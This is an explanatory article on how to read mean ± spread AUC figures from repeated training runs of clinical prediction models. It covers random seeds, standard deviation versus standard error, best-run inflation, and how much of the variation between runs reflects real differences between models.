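# AUC averaged over repeated training runs: judging small differences between clinical prediction models

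## AUC, random seeds and the plus-minus sign in a results table

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition now. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a later outcome, such as death in hospital. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to refer for further tests or whether to start a treatment. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) estimate in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the reporting guideline for such studies, that thousands of new models are produced each year. The Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease is a well-known older model.

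Many of the newer models are neural networks, which calculate a patient's risk using layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training involves chance, so training the same network twice on the same patients produces two slightly different models. Researchers usually deal with this by training the network several times and reporting an average and a spread. For example, *KAT-GNN* (2025), which presents a risk model for health records, gives its results as mean ± standard deviation over 30 runs. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a network five times to predict death among intensive-care patients and reported an AUC of 0.878 ± 0.004. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know what an AUC measures and what changed between the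 runs.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their patients into a training set, a validation set and a test set. A program called an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to bring the predicted risks closer to the known outcomes in the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as how large to make the network or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the performance they publish.

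*Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* (Varoquaux and Colliot, 2023) explains why the validation set has to be separate from the test set. If developers use the test set to pick the best of several models, they partly pick the one that happened to suit those patients, and its test result comes out too high. Uddin and colleagues used 14,172 intensive-care stays for training, 3,037 for validation and 3,038 for testing. They stopped a training run once the validation AUC had not improved for 15 passes through the data, and kept the weights from the pass with the highest AUC.

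The word "validation" is confusing here because in machine learning it often means the data used for tuning, while in many medical papers it means the data used to measure final performance. Collins and colleagues note both meanings and avoid using the word for the second.

### Counting pairs

Using a risk score to make decisions requires a threshold, such as flagging every patient who scores 0.50 or more. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome who are flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more patients in both groups. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false-positive rate across all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Some papers call it the AUROC or "c statistic".

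The area has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, ties counting half. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For a test set with n₁ patients who had the outcome and n₂ who did not, Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, writes it as a count over all pairs:

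AUC = (1 / n₁n₂) × Σ ψ(score with outcome, score without outcome)

where ψ is 1 if the patient with the outcome has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise.

We can do this by hand with seven made-up patients. Three died, with scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and four survived, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each patient who died with each who survived gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

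| | Survivor, 0.70 | Survivor, 0.40 | Survivor, 0.30 | Survivor, 0.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died, 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Died, 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Died, 0.40 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The sum is 9½, and 9½ / 12 = 0.79.

The area under the curve is the same number. As the threshold falls, sensitivity stays at 1/3 while the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1/4, which contributes an area of 1/12. Sensitivity then jumps to 2/3 and, because of the tie at 0.40, climbs along a slope to 1 while the false-positive rate rises from 1/4 to 1/2, which adds 5/24. Sensitivity stays at 1 over the remaining half, which adds 1/2. The total is 19/24, or 0.79. The two methods always agree. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank statistic, which is another form of this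 count of pairs.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Kim, Arun and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers*. Halving all seven scores above, for example, still gives a sum of 9½. A model can therefore have a good AUC even if its predicted risks are badly wrong. Uddin and colleagues trained on batches with roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only about 13% of their patients died, and the raw risks came out much too high. When they applied the network to patients from 205 other hospitals, its mean AUC was a respectable 0.809, but its mean squared error was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 obtained by giving every patient the same average risk. Rescaling the predictions cut the error to 0.088. This kind of rescaling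 keeps patients in the same order, so it could not have changed the AUC of any single run.

The AUC of 0.79 is also specific to those seven patients. A test set only estimates the model's true AUC, which is the value the model would reach on an unlimited number of patients from the same population.

### What a random seed changes

Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the steps of neural-network training that depend on the seed. The program draws the network's starting weights at random and shuffles the training data before each pass. Many networks also use dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly selected units to zero during training so that the network does not fit the training patients too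 closely. Image models often add data augmentation, which randomly alters the training examples, such as by flipping a picture left to right.

Unlike a choice of network size, choosing seed 43 over seed 42 gives no reason to expect better performance on future patients. Authors sometimes fix one seed to make their results repeatable, but Varoquaux and Colliot call the resulting stability misleading, because the choice is arbitrary and the result is little guide to how the method behaves in general. A fixed seed may not even make a run repeatable. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe low-level software libraries whose operations vary slightly between executions for the sake of speed. The seed does not control this variation, so users can only switch it off, which reduced speed by around 15% in the library that Summers and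 Dinneen tested.

The random seed does not affect a fully trained logistic regression. The model multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Plotted against the weights, the misfit between predicted and actual outcomes forms a bowl with one lowest point. The optimiser reaches that point wherever it starts and in whatever order it takes the patients, provided it runs to convergence, when no further step reduces the misfit. Training with ten different seeds therefore produces the same model ten times, and the standard deviation of its AUC is zero.

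A neural network has at least one intermediate ("hidden") layer between the inputs and the output, which gives the loss surface many valleys. Where the optimiser ends up depends on where it started and on every step it took. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice, with everything identical except one weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer can represent, on the order of 0.0000000005. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. By the end both were near 90%, but they were different networks. Over 100 runs, this change produced nearly as much spread in accuracy as varying every source of randomness together (0.21 against 0.26 percentage points). The same change altered no test predictions in linear models, whose loss surface has a single valley, as in logistic regression, but adding one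 hidden layer brought the spread back. These are accuracies on images, so the sizes do not carry over to AUCs in hospital patients, but the mechanism is not specific to images.

Holding some of the random steps fixed does little to reduce the variation between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 4,000 long training runs in which only the starting weights differed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when data order and augmentation also varied.

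In some papers, though, the seed determines both the training and the split of patients into training, validation and test sets. *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025), for example, used five seeds and five different splits. The figure after the plus-minus sign then includes variation from both the patients and the training, so a reader cannot compare it with the ± 0.004 of Uddin and colleagues, who kept the split fixed. Under a checklist in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), authors must state which kinds of variation their error bars capture, and the methods section is the place to look for this.

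### The trained model and the training procedure

In this literature, "model" can mean a training procedure or a trained model, and a claim such as "B is better than A" can be about either. A training procedure consists of an architecture, a way of handling the data, and an optimiser with its settings. A trained model is the particular set of weights that one run of the procedure produces, which a hospital could install. Varoquaux and Colliot observe that the literature often conflates the evaluation of the two. Methods researchers mostly want to know about the procedure, so for them variation between seeds is noise to average out. A hospital that installs one trained model is interested in how that model performs, because its patients get only that model's predictions.

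The mean AUC over several training runs estimates how well a single model trained by the same procedure will do on average, which is how Uddin and colleagues define their main result. Their mean is 0.878, but none of their five trained models need have exactly that AUC. They also report an ensemble, which averages the predicted risks of all five models, and they treat it as the version one would deploy. An ensemble's AUC generally differs from the mean of its models' AUCs.

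### A worked example

The following example is invented. A research group has two training procedures, A and B, for predicting death in hospital. It trains each of them five times, with a new seed for every run and the same division of patients throughout. It then scores all ten trained models on one test set of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 died. The AUCs, from lowest to highest, are:

| Procedure | AUC of the five trained models | Mean |
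|---|---|---|
| A | 0.841, 0.845, 0.847, 0.849, 0.853 | 0.847 |
| B | 0.848, 0.851, 0.853, 0.855, 0.858 | 0.853 |

In a paper, these results would probably appear as 0.847 ± 0.004 for A and 0.853 ± 0.004 for B, where the second number is the standard deviation, which measures the runs' spread around their mean. B's result would be in bold, accompanied by the claim that B outperforms A.

Gaps of this size are common. On the three test sets from its home hospital, the network of Uddin and colleagues had an AUC 0.007 to 0.011 lower than that of gradient boosting, a standard method built from decision trees. In the invented test set, 100 deaths and 900 survivors make 90,000 pairs. A model with A's mean AUC puts 76,230 of them in the right order and a model with B's mean puts 76,770, so the gain of 0.006 is 540 pairs.

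For these particular trained models, "B is better than A" is mostly true: of the 25 ways to pair one of A's models with one of B's, B's model has the higher AUC in 21, A's has the higher AUC in three, and one is a tie. As a claim about the procedures, it also covers the seeds the group could have used but didn't, and the patients who could have been in the test set but weren't. Whether the gain of 0.006 is real in that broader sense is a separate question from whether a gain of that size would make any difference to the patients.

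## Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval across runs

The research group in the worked example puts the standard deviation after the plus-minus sign. Other groups put the standard error there, or half the width of a confidence interval. All three are calculated from the same five AUCs, but they measure different things, and for five runs the largest is almost three times the smallest.

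### Three numbers from the same five AUCs

For n runs, the standard deviation (SD), or spread around the mean, is:

SD = √[ Σ (AUC of each run − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

The AUCs of A's five models differ from their mean of 0.847 by −0.006, −0.002, 0, +0.002 and +0.006. The squared differences add up to 0.000080. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0045. For B, the squared differences add up to 0.000058, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0038.

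The standard error (SE) measures how far the mean of these runs is likely to be from the mean of an unlimited number of runs:

SE = SD / √n

With five runs, dividing each SD by √5 (2.24) gives standard errors of 0.0020 for A and 0.0017 for B. Extra runs shrink the standard error but not the SD, because new runs vary as much as the earlier ones. If A's SD stayed at 0.0045, thirty runs would reduce its standard error to 0.0008.

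A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

mean ± t × SE

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of runs minus one. It is close to 1.96 with many runs but larger with five, at 2.776, because the SD in the formula is itself a rough estimate. The interval for A is then 0.841 to 0.853 (half-width 0.0056), and the interval for B is 0.848 to 0.858 (half-width 0.0047). If the group repeated the exercise many times, with five new seeds each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run mean. With 1.96 in place of 2.776, only about 88% would.

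| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0045 | 0.0038 |
| Standard error | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 0.0056 | 0.0047 |

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty due to the choice of seed. A thousand runs of A would make the interval very narrow but would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 100 deaths in the test set.

The formulas also assume that the AUCs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and that the runs are independent. Runs with different seeds on fixed data are independent, but the rounds of a cross-validation are not, because their training sets overlap. With five rounds, for example, the data are divided into five parts, and each part is used for testing after training on the other four. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked intervals from cross-validation on more than 1,700 datasets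 against the AUC on a large set of held-out data. The 95% intervals contained this AUC 55% of the time with the multiplier 1.96, and 70% with the correct t multiplier.

### When a paper does not say which number it gives

Suppose the group reports 0.847 ± 0.002 for A and 0.853 ± 0.002 for B without saying that the ± values are standard errors. A reader who takes them for SDs will think that the two sets of AUCs hardly overlap, and that a model from B would beat a model from A about 98% of the time. In the actual results, B's model had the higher AUC in 21 of 25 pairings (84%).

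If a paper reports an unlabelled ± 0.004 from five runs, the SD of single runs is 0.0040 if that number is an SD, 0.0089 if it is a standard error, and 0.0032 if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. A reader who knows the number of runs can convert any of the three into the others, but must first know which one the paper reports.

Software can cause a smaller discrepancy. Some programs calculate the SD by dividing the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. This "population" formula is correct when the n values are the whole population, but five runs are a sample of all the runs the group could have made. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, divides by n by default, while pandas, a Python library for data tables, divides by n − 1. With five runs, the population formula gives an SD 11% smaller, which would turn A's 0.0045 into 0.0040. The SD is 18% smaller with three runs and 2% smaller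 with thirty.

Even a clearly labelled 95% interval may not measure variation between training runs. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, reports an accuracy of 97.76% (95% interval 96.63% to 98.52%) for a model that withholds its least certain predictions. That interval reflects the limited number of test images. Alshamlan did not fix the random seeds and states that each figure describes a single experimental configuration, so the interval does not show how accuracy might change if the model were trained again.

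Medical imaging papers in 2023 often reported variability poorly or not at all. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the outlining of organs or tumours in images, from that year's MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing. Of these papers, 54.8% reported no variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. About a fifth gave an SD, but 61.7% of those didn't explain how it was calculated. Of all 221 papers, 83.3% claimed to outperform the state of the art.

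Christodoulou and colleagues could estimate the missing intervals for 77 of the papers. The performance measure was the Dice score, which rates the overlap between a computed outline and the reference outline from 0 to 1. They used the same formula as above, with the number of test cases in place of the number of runs. Most papers gave no SD, so Christodoulou and colleagues predicted it from the mean score, using a relationship fitted to data from one imaging competition and checked against 56 others. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median lead of the best method over the runner-up was 0.01.

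These figures cover segmentation papers from one conference in one year. In segmentation, every image has its own Dice score, so a reported SD may be the spread over patients. In risk prediction, a single patient has no AUC because calculating one requires pairs of patients, so a spread of AUCs has to come from repeated training, different splits of the data or resampling of the test set.

Even when error bars are known to show the SD, they are not a reliable way to compare two methods. Some researchers call a new method better if its mean minus one SD exceeds the baseline's mean plus one SD. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) tests this rule in a simulation on an image-classification task, where a researcher reports only the seeds that make a method with no real advantage look better. The rule led to far more false claims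 of improvement than a paired t-test did.

### How well a few runs determine the SD

The SD from a handful of runs is a very rough estimate of the spread that many runs would show. If the AUCs are normally distributed, the sum of their squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs. With five runs, and so four degrees of freedom, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14. The 95% confidence interval for the true SD therefore runs from √(4/11.14) = 0.60 to √(4/0.484) = 2.87 times the observed SD. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs, along with the half-width of the confidence interval for the mean.

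| Training runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the observed SD | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean, as a multiple of the observed SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.37 |

For A, the true SD could be anywhere from 0.0027 to 0.0129. The gap of 0.006 between A and B is more than twice the SD at the low end of that range and less than half the SD at the high end.

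The intervals for the SD extend much further above the estimate than below it because a few runs can easily land close together by chance. If a paper reports an SD of 0.001 from three runs, the true SD could be 0.006.

For the same reason, five runs are too few to show that one procedure is more stable than another. B's SD is smaller than A's, but its confidence interval, from 0.0023 to 0.0109, is nearly the same as A's. With five runs of each procedure, one SD would have to be about 3.1 times the other for a standard test at the 5% level to show a significant difference.

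Machine learning papers have usually reported few runs. The *survey of machine learning experimental methods at neurips2019 and iclr2020*, which covers two of the field's main conferences, found that papers typically reported four results per model and task. With four runs, the true SD can be between 0.57 and 3.7 times the observed one. Only about half of the papers used a different seed for each experiment, so the spread of results did not measure the same thing in every paper. *KAT-GNN* reports results from 30 runs, which is unusually many by this standard and enough to estimate the SD to within about a third.

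### The average run and the best run

The mean over runs estimates the AUC of an average run, not that of an ensemble or of the best run. The best of several runs has a higher AUC than the mean even when the seeds differ only by luck, and the gap grows with the number of seeds. For a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 SDs above it. In the worked example, the group could compare B's best run (0.858) with A's mean (0.847) and report a gain of 0.011, nearly double the difference in means. It could also compare A's best run (0.853) with B's mean (also 0.853) and report no difference.

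Roth measured the effect on 1,965 datasets, using between 5 and 100 seeds for each. The two models were a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. The table shows how far the best AUC exceeded the average, next to what the bell-shaped distribution predicts for procedure A.

| Seeds tried | Expected lead of the best run, in SDs | Expected lead for A (SD 0.0045) | Random forest, measured by Roth | Logistic regression, measured by Roth |
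|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.000 |

The random-forest figures follow the theory closely, since dividing each by the expected lead gives an SD between 0.010 and 0.011 in every row. Each doubling of the number of seeds adds about 0.003. For procedure A, reporting the best of ten seeds would add 0.007 on average, more than the difference between A and B.

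These are averages over very different datasets, and the typical effect is probably smaller. In a separate experiment, the median SD across random-forest seeds was 0.0027, which would make the best of ten seeds about 0.004 better than the mean. A minority of datasets with a much larger spread may have raised the average. Roth did not test neural networks in these experiments, so the effects may differ in size for them.

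In another of Roth's experiments, which covered all 2,047 datasets, the best of ten seeds exceeded the average by 0.045, almost three times the 0.016 in the table. Roth does not explain the difference. The 82 additional datasets cannot account for it, since their average inflation would have to be about 0.74. The seeds in that experiment may also have changed how the data were divided, in which case the best result would reflect a favourable division as well as a favourable training run.

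The 0.016 figure is the better guide to the effect of training seeds alone. Logistic regression showed no inflation in the same experiment, as expected if the seeds changed only the training. The figures for 100 seeds also conflict. Roth's (2026) web summary of the study, *Which leakage types actually matter?*, gives an inflation of 0.08, while the paper gives 0.026.

The inflation also depends on the amount of data. With ten seeds, it fell from 0.137 at 50 rows to 0.059 at 2,000 rows and 0.007 at 5,000. Roth concludes that it effectively vanishes by 5,000 rows. However, the figures for 5,000 rows and above come from a different selection of datasets, and the inflation had barely changed between 500 and 2,000 rows. The drop between 2,000 and 5,000 rows may therefore partly reflect the change of datasets.

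Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing the seed on the validation set, as with any other choice between models.

In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect the parasite that causes Chagas disease, an infection found mainly in Latin America, in smartphone photographs of blood from infected mice. Five seeds gave AUCs of 0.916, 0.918, 0.929, 0.946 and 0.961 on 420 test images. They report 0.934 ± 0.019, label it as mean and SD, and call the mean their estimate of expected performance. Reporting only the best run would have raised the AUC by 0.027, which could distort a comparison with another model. The five published values confirm that the SD was calculated with the n − 1 formula, since the population formula would have given 0.017.

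For the comparison with an earlier model, however, Lee and colleagues used the run with the highest test AUC. They state this openly, and they conclude that their classifier outperformed the earlier one on every reported measure except recall, another name for sensitivity. The averages over the five runs lead to a different conclusion:

| Measure | Best run | Mean of five runs | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
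| AUC | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| Precision (share of flagged images that contain the parasite) | 95.7% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| Recall | 88.2% | 83.5% | 90.5% |
| F1 (a combination of precision and recall) | 91.8% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| Specificity | 92.2% | 90.8% | 88.5% |

The new model's best run beats the earlier model on five of the six measures, and its average run does so on two. Both comparisons are rough because the earlier model classified individual objects that might be parasites, while the new one classified whole images.

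Lee and colleagues calculated the confidence interval printed beside the 0.961 by repeatedly resampling the test images and scoring the same trained model each time, so it does not correct for the choice of run. That interval is 0.940 to 0.978, which excludes the mean of the five runs. An interval for that mean, calculated from the five AUCs with the formula above, is 0.910 to 0.958. It includes the earlier model's 0.942 but not the 0.961.

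In the same study, Lee and colleagues also compared designs using one run of each. With seed 42, the full network had an AUC of 0.929, and a version without its feature pyramid, the part that combines image details at several scales, had 0.917. They point out that this gap of 0.012 is smaller than their SD of 0.019 and describe the benefit as small rather than decisive. The relevant SD is that of the difference between two runs, which is larger because both runs vary. If the two designs have the same SD and their runs vary independently, it is √2 × 0.019, or 0.027, more than twice the observed gap.

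## How far AUC moves between runs, and how much of the movement is real

Procedure A's five AUCs range from 0.841 to 0.853, with an SD of 0.0045. In published medical imaging studies, the SD between training runs can be as small as 0.0001 or as large as 0.09. Even a large spread does not show that some runs produced better models, because a model can score higher just because it happens to work well on the patients in the test set.

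### Measured spreads

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained the same network 50 times to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays, such as pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They followed the design of CheXNet, an earlier chest X-ray model. The runs differed only in the order of the training images. Each run started from the same weights, which came from training on everyday photographs, and used the same 78,468 images and settings.

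All 50 models were scored on 22,433 test images and again on a subset of 792. The subset had 100 normal X-rays and 50 with each finding, except hernia, which had only 42 cases in the whole test set. The 95% range was the gap between the second-highest and second-lowest of the 50 AUCs.

| Finding | Mean AUC, full test set | 95% range, 22,433 images | 95% range, 792 images | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
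| Effusion | 0.883 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 4.5-fold |
| Infiltration | 0.712 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 3.3-fold |
| Nodule | 0.772 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 4.3-fold |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.906 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 3.1-fold |
| Mass | 0.837 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 2.7-fold |
| Fibrosis | 0.827 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 1.9-fold |
| Pneumonia | 0.760 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 2.3-fold |
| Hernia | 0.911 | 0.067 | 0.082 | 1.2-fold |

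Across all 14 findings, the median range was 0.012 on the full set and 0.032 on the subset. If the AUCs are normally distributed, such a range is about 3.7 SDs wide, so the SD on the full set would be about 0.001 for effusion, 0.006 for pneumonia and 0.018 for hernia.

The same 50 networks predicted every finding, so the differences between findings probably have a lot to do with the number of cases. The networks' average predicted probabilities suggest that the full set contained about 2,900 X-rays with effusion and 270 with pneumonia. The same method gives 45 for hernia, close to the true 42.

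Test sets in medical research are usually much smaller than 22,433. In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2024) retrained three published cancer-detection systems with new seeds and tested them on a few hundred patients each. The prostate and pancreatic cancer systems are ensembles of 5 networks each, and the lung nodule system is an ensemble of 20. For each run, they retrained the whole ensemble.

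| Task | Test cases (with cancer) | Ensembles trained | Mean AUC | SD | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 300 (88) | 7 | 0.895 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Pancreatic cancer, CT | 361 (281) | 7 | 0.903 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| Malignant lung nodules, CT | 602 (62) | 10 | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Averaging several networks reduces the spread. The AUCs of the individual networks in these ensembles had SDs between 0.010 and 0.024. Part of this spread comes from the training data, since the networks in each ensemble trained on different portions of the development set.

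Spreads of this size can change how competing models rank. Bosma and colleagues measured an SD of 0.013 in the ranking score of a prostate cancer competition, which averages the AUC with a score for locating tumours. If every competitor's method varied that much, the winner would have only a 38% chance of winning again after everyone retrained. *Nanopath* (2026), an open leaderboard for models that analyse tissue slides, retrains promising entries with new seeds. It required a new leader to gain at least 0.006 on a composite score, and one retrained entry with a gain of 0.0041 did not qualify.

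In *BrainFusionNet*, Chidambaram and Venugopal (2026) trained a network with five seeds to sort brain MRI images into three tumour types and no tumour. The AUCs were all between 0.9992 and 0.9995, with an SD of 0.0001. AUC can vary very little when nearly every pair is in the right order. Each run misclassified two to four of the 1,600 test images. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may be in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier.

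Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, trained a network to sort brain MRI slices into four stages of Alzheimer's disease and reported a main AUC of 0.9954, averaged over the stages. When they retrained the network with three seeds on the same data, the AUCs were 0.592, 0.673 and 0.778 (mean 0.681, SD 0.093). Half of the test slices came from people without dementia, so always answering "no dementia" would be 50% accurate. The three runs were 29%, 52% and 53% accurate, which suggests that training largely failed each time. The main AUC is 0.22 above the best of the three, so ordinary variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gap.

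### Lucky runs on a second set of images

A trained model's AUC on the test set is an estimate of its true AUC. If all five of A's models had a true AUC of 0.847, their test-set AUCs would still differ, because each model ranks different patients wrongly and 1,000 patients are too few for the differences to cancel out. The model with 0.853 would be no better for future patients than the one with 0.841.

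Keller Jordan studied this question in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, using accuracy instead of AUC. The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the mean accuracy was 94.42% and the SD was 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

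Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000. If some seeds produce better models, runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other. They did after four passes, but after 64 passes the correlation had nearly disappeared. The best run on one half was no better than average on the other. Judging from the overall spread, the top quarter of runs on one half were about 0.27 points above average on that half, but they were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

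The previous section suggested choosing a seed on the validation set, which avoids biasing the test result. In this experiment, doing so would hardly have improved that result.

The correlation disappeared because the fully trained networks made nearly independent errors on different images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did.

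A network's test result is then like the total of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and n is the number of test images, independent errors give:

variance of test-set error between runs = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts an SD of 0.145 points for the 64-pass runs, close to the observed 0.149. For the four-pass runs, it predicts 0.22, but the observed SD was 0.56, so luck on individual images cannot explain the spread between these briefly trained networks.

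### Estimating the real variance

Jordan proves that the variance between runs on a test set is, on average, at least as large as the variance in their true error rates. For test images drawn at random from the population:

expected test-set variance = (1 − 1/n) × variance of true error + (1/n) × average variance per image

The last term is luck, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The variance of true error does not shrink, because it reflects real differences between the trained models. Rearranging the equation gives an unbiased estimate of it:

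real variance = n/(n − 1) × [test-set variance − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For the fully trained networks, the estimated SD of true accuracy was 0.033 points, so real differences made up about a twentieth of the variance seen on the test set. For the four-pass networks, it was 0.52 points, so most of the variance came from real differences.

The mean over runs needs no such correction, because mean accuracy on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of mean true accuracy, whether or not true accuracy differs between runs.

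Estimating the real variance requires every run's prediction for every test image, and enough runs to measure the variance well. With five runs, the estimate of the SD is too rough for the subtraction to be very informative.

### Predicting the spread from the error rate

For problems with two outcomes, Jordan also derives a formula that predicts the spread without repeated training. It relies on class-wise calibration, which means that if 30% of runs predict that a certain kind of patient will die, then 30% of those patients do die.

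Under class-wise calibration, if we group all patients for whom a share q of the runs predict death, a share q of the group die. For each patient who dies, the share of runs that wrongly predicted survival is 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q of patients survive, and a share q of the runs are wrong about each of them. The average error rate in this group is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

For any one of these patients, the variance of the error between runs is q(1 − q), which is half the group's error rate. This holds for every value of q, so if the real variance is negligible:

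variance of test-set error between runs ≈ error rate / (2n)

With an error rate of 15% and 1,000 test patients, the SD is √(0.15/2000) = 0.0087, or about 0.9 percentage points (about nine patients), even when there is no real difference between the runs. The best and worst of five such runs would be about 2 points apart on average.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class problems, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predicted and observed spreads agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

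Clinical models may not meet the calibration condition. For example, the mortality model of Uddin and colleagues gave raw risks that were much too high, so a score of 0.50 meant roughly average risk. If half the runs put a patient above 0.50, that patient's chance of dying is probably closer to the average of 13% than to the 50% that the formula assumes. The estimate of real variance in the previous subsection does not depend on calibration.

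With more than two classes, the formula gives a lower limit on the variance, equal to the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the brain-tumour network, with four classes, 1,600 images and an error rate of 0.2%, the SD of accuracy should be at least 0.056 percentage points. The five accuracies that Chidambaram and Venugopal report have an SD of 0.050 percentage points, which is consistent with that limit given so few runs. Chance differences in how two or three images were classified are enough to explain why the runs differed.

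### When some runs really are better

Jordan found two main exceptions among fully trained networks. The first occurred when fine-tuning, which adapts an existing network to a new task through further training, was unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

| | SD of accuracy on the test set | Estimated SD of true accuracy | Share of variance that is real |
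|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

Picking the best of several runs on a validation set would produce a better BERT-large model. It would do little for BERT-base, whose top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports another case from language-model fine-tuning, in which changing only the seed produced roughly twice the usual sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Errors that are independent across questions cannot produce more variance between runs than this formula gives. If the estimate is right, at least half of the variance came from runs that did better or worse across many questions at once.

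The other exception was test data that differed from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimated SD of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the standard validation images and 0.071 on a newer set collected to resemble the original. On three sets of a different kind, it ranged from 0.179 to 0.257 and was highest on sketches.

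Networks that were equally good on familiar images differed in how well they handled unfamiliar ones. The networks that did best on sketches had no advantage on photographs of objects in unusual settings, so these differences did not make one network better in general. Runs of a clinical model might differ in a similar way at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the training data.

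The real spread can also rise sharply when the observed spread rises only slightly. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps, from its best value, the SD on the CIFAR-10 test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

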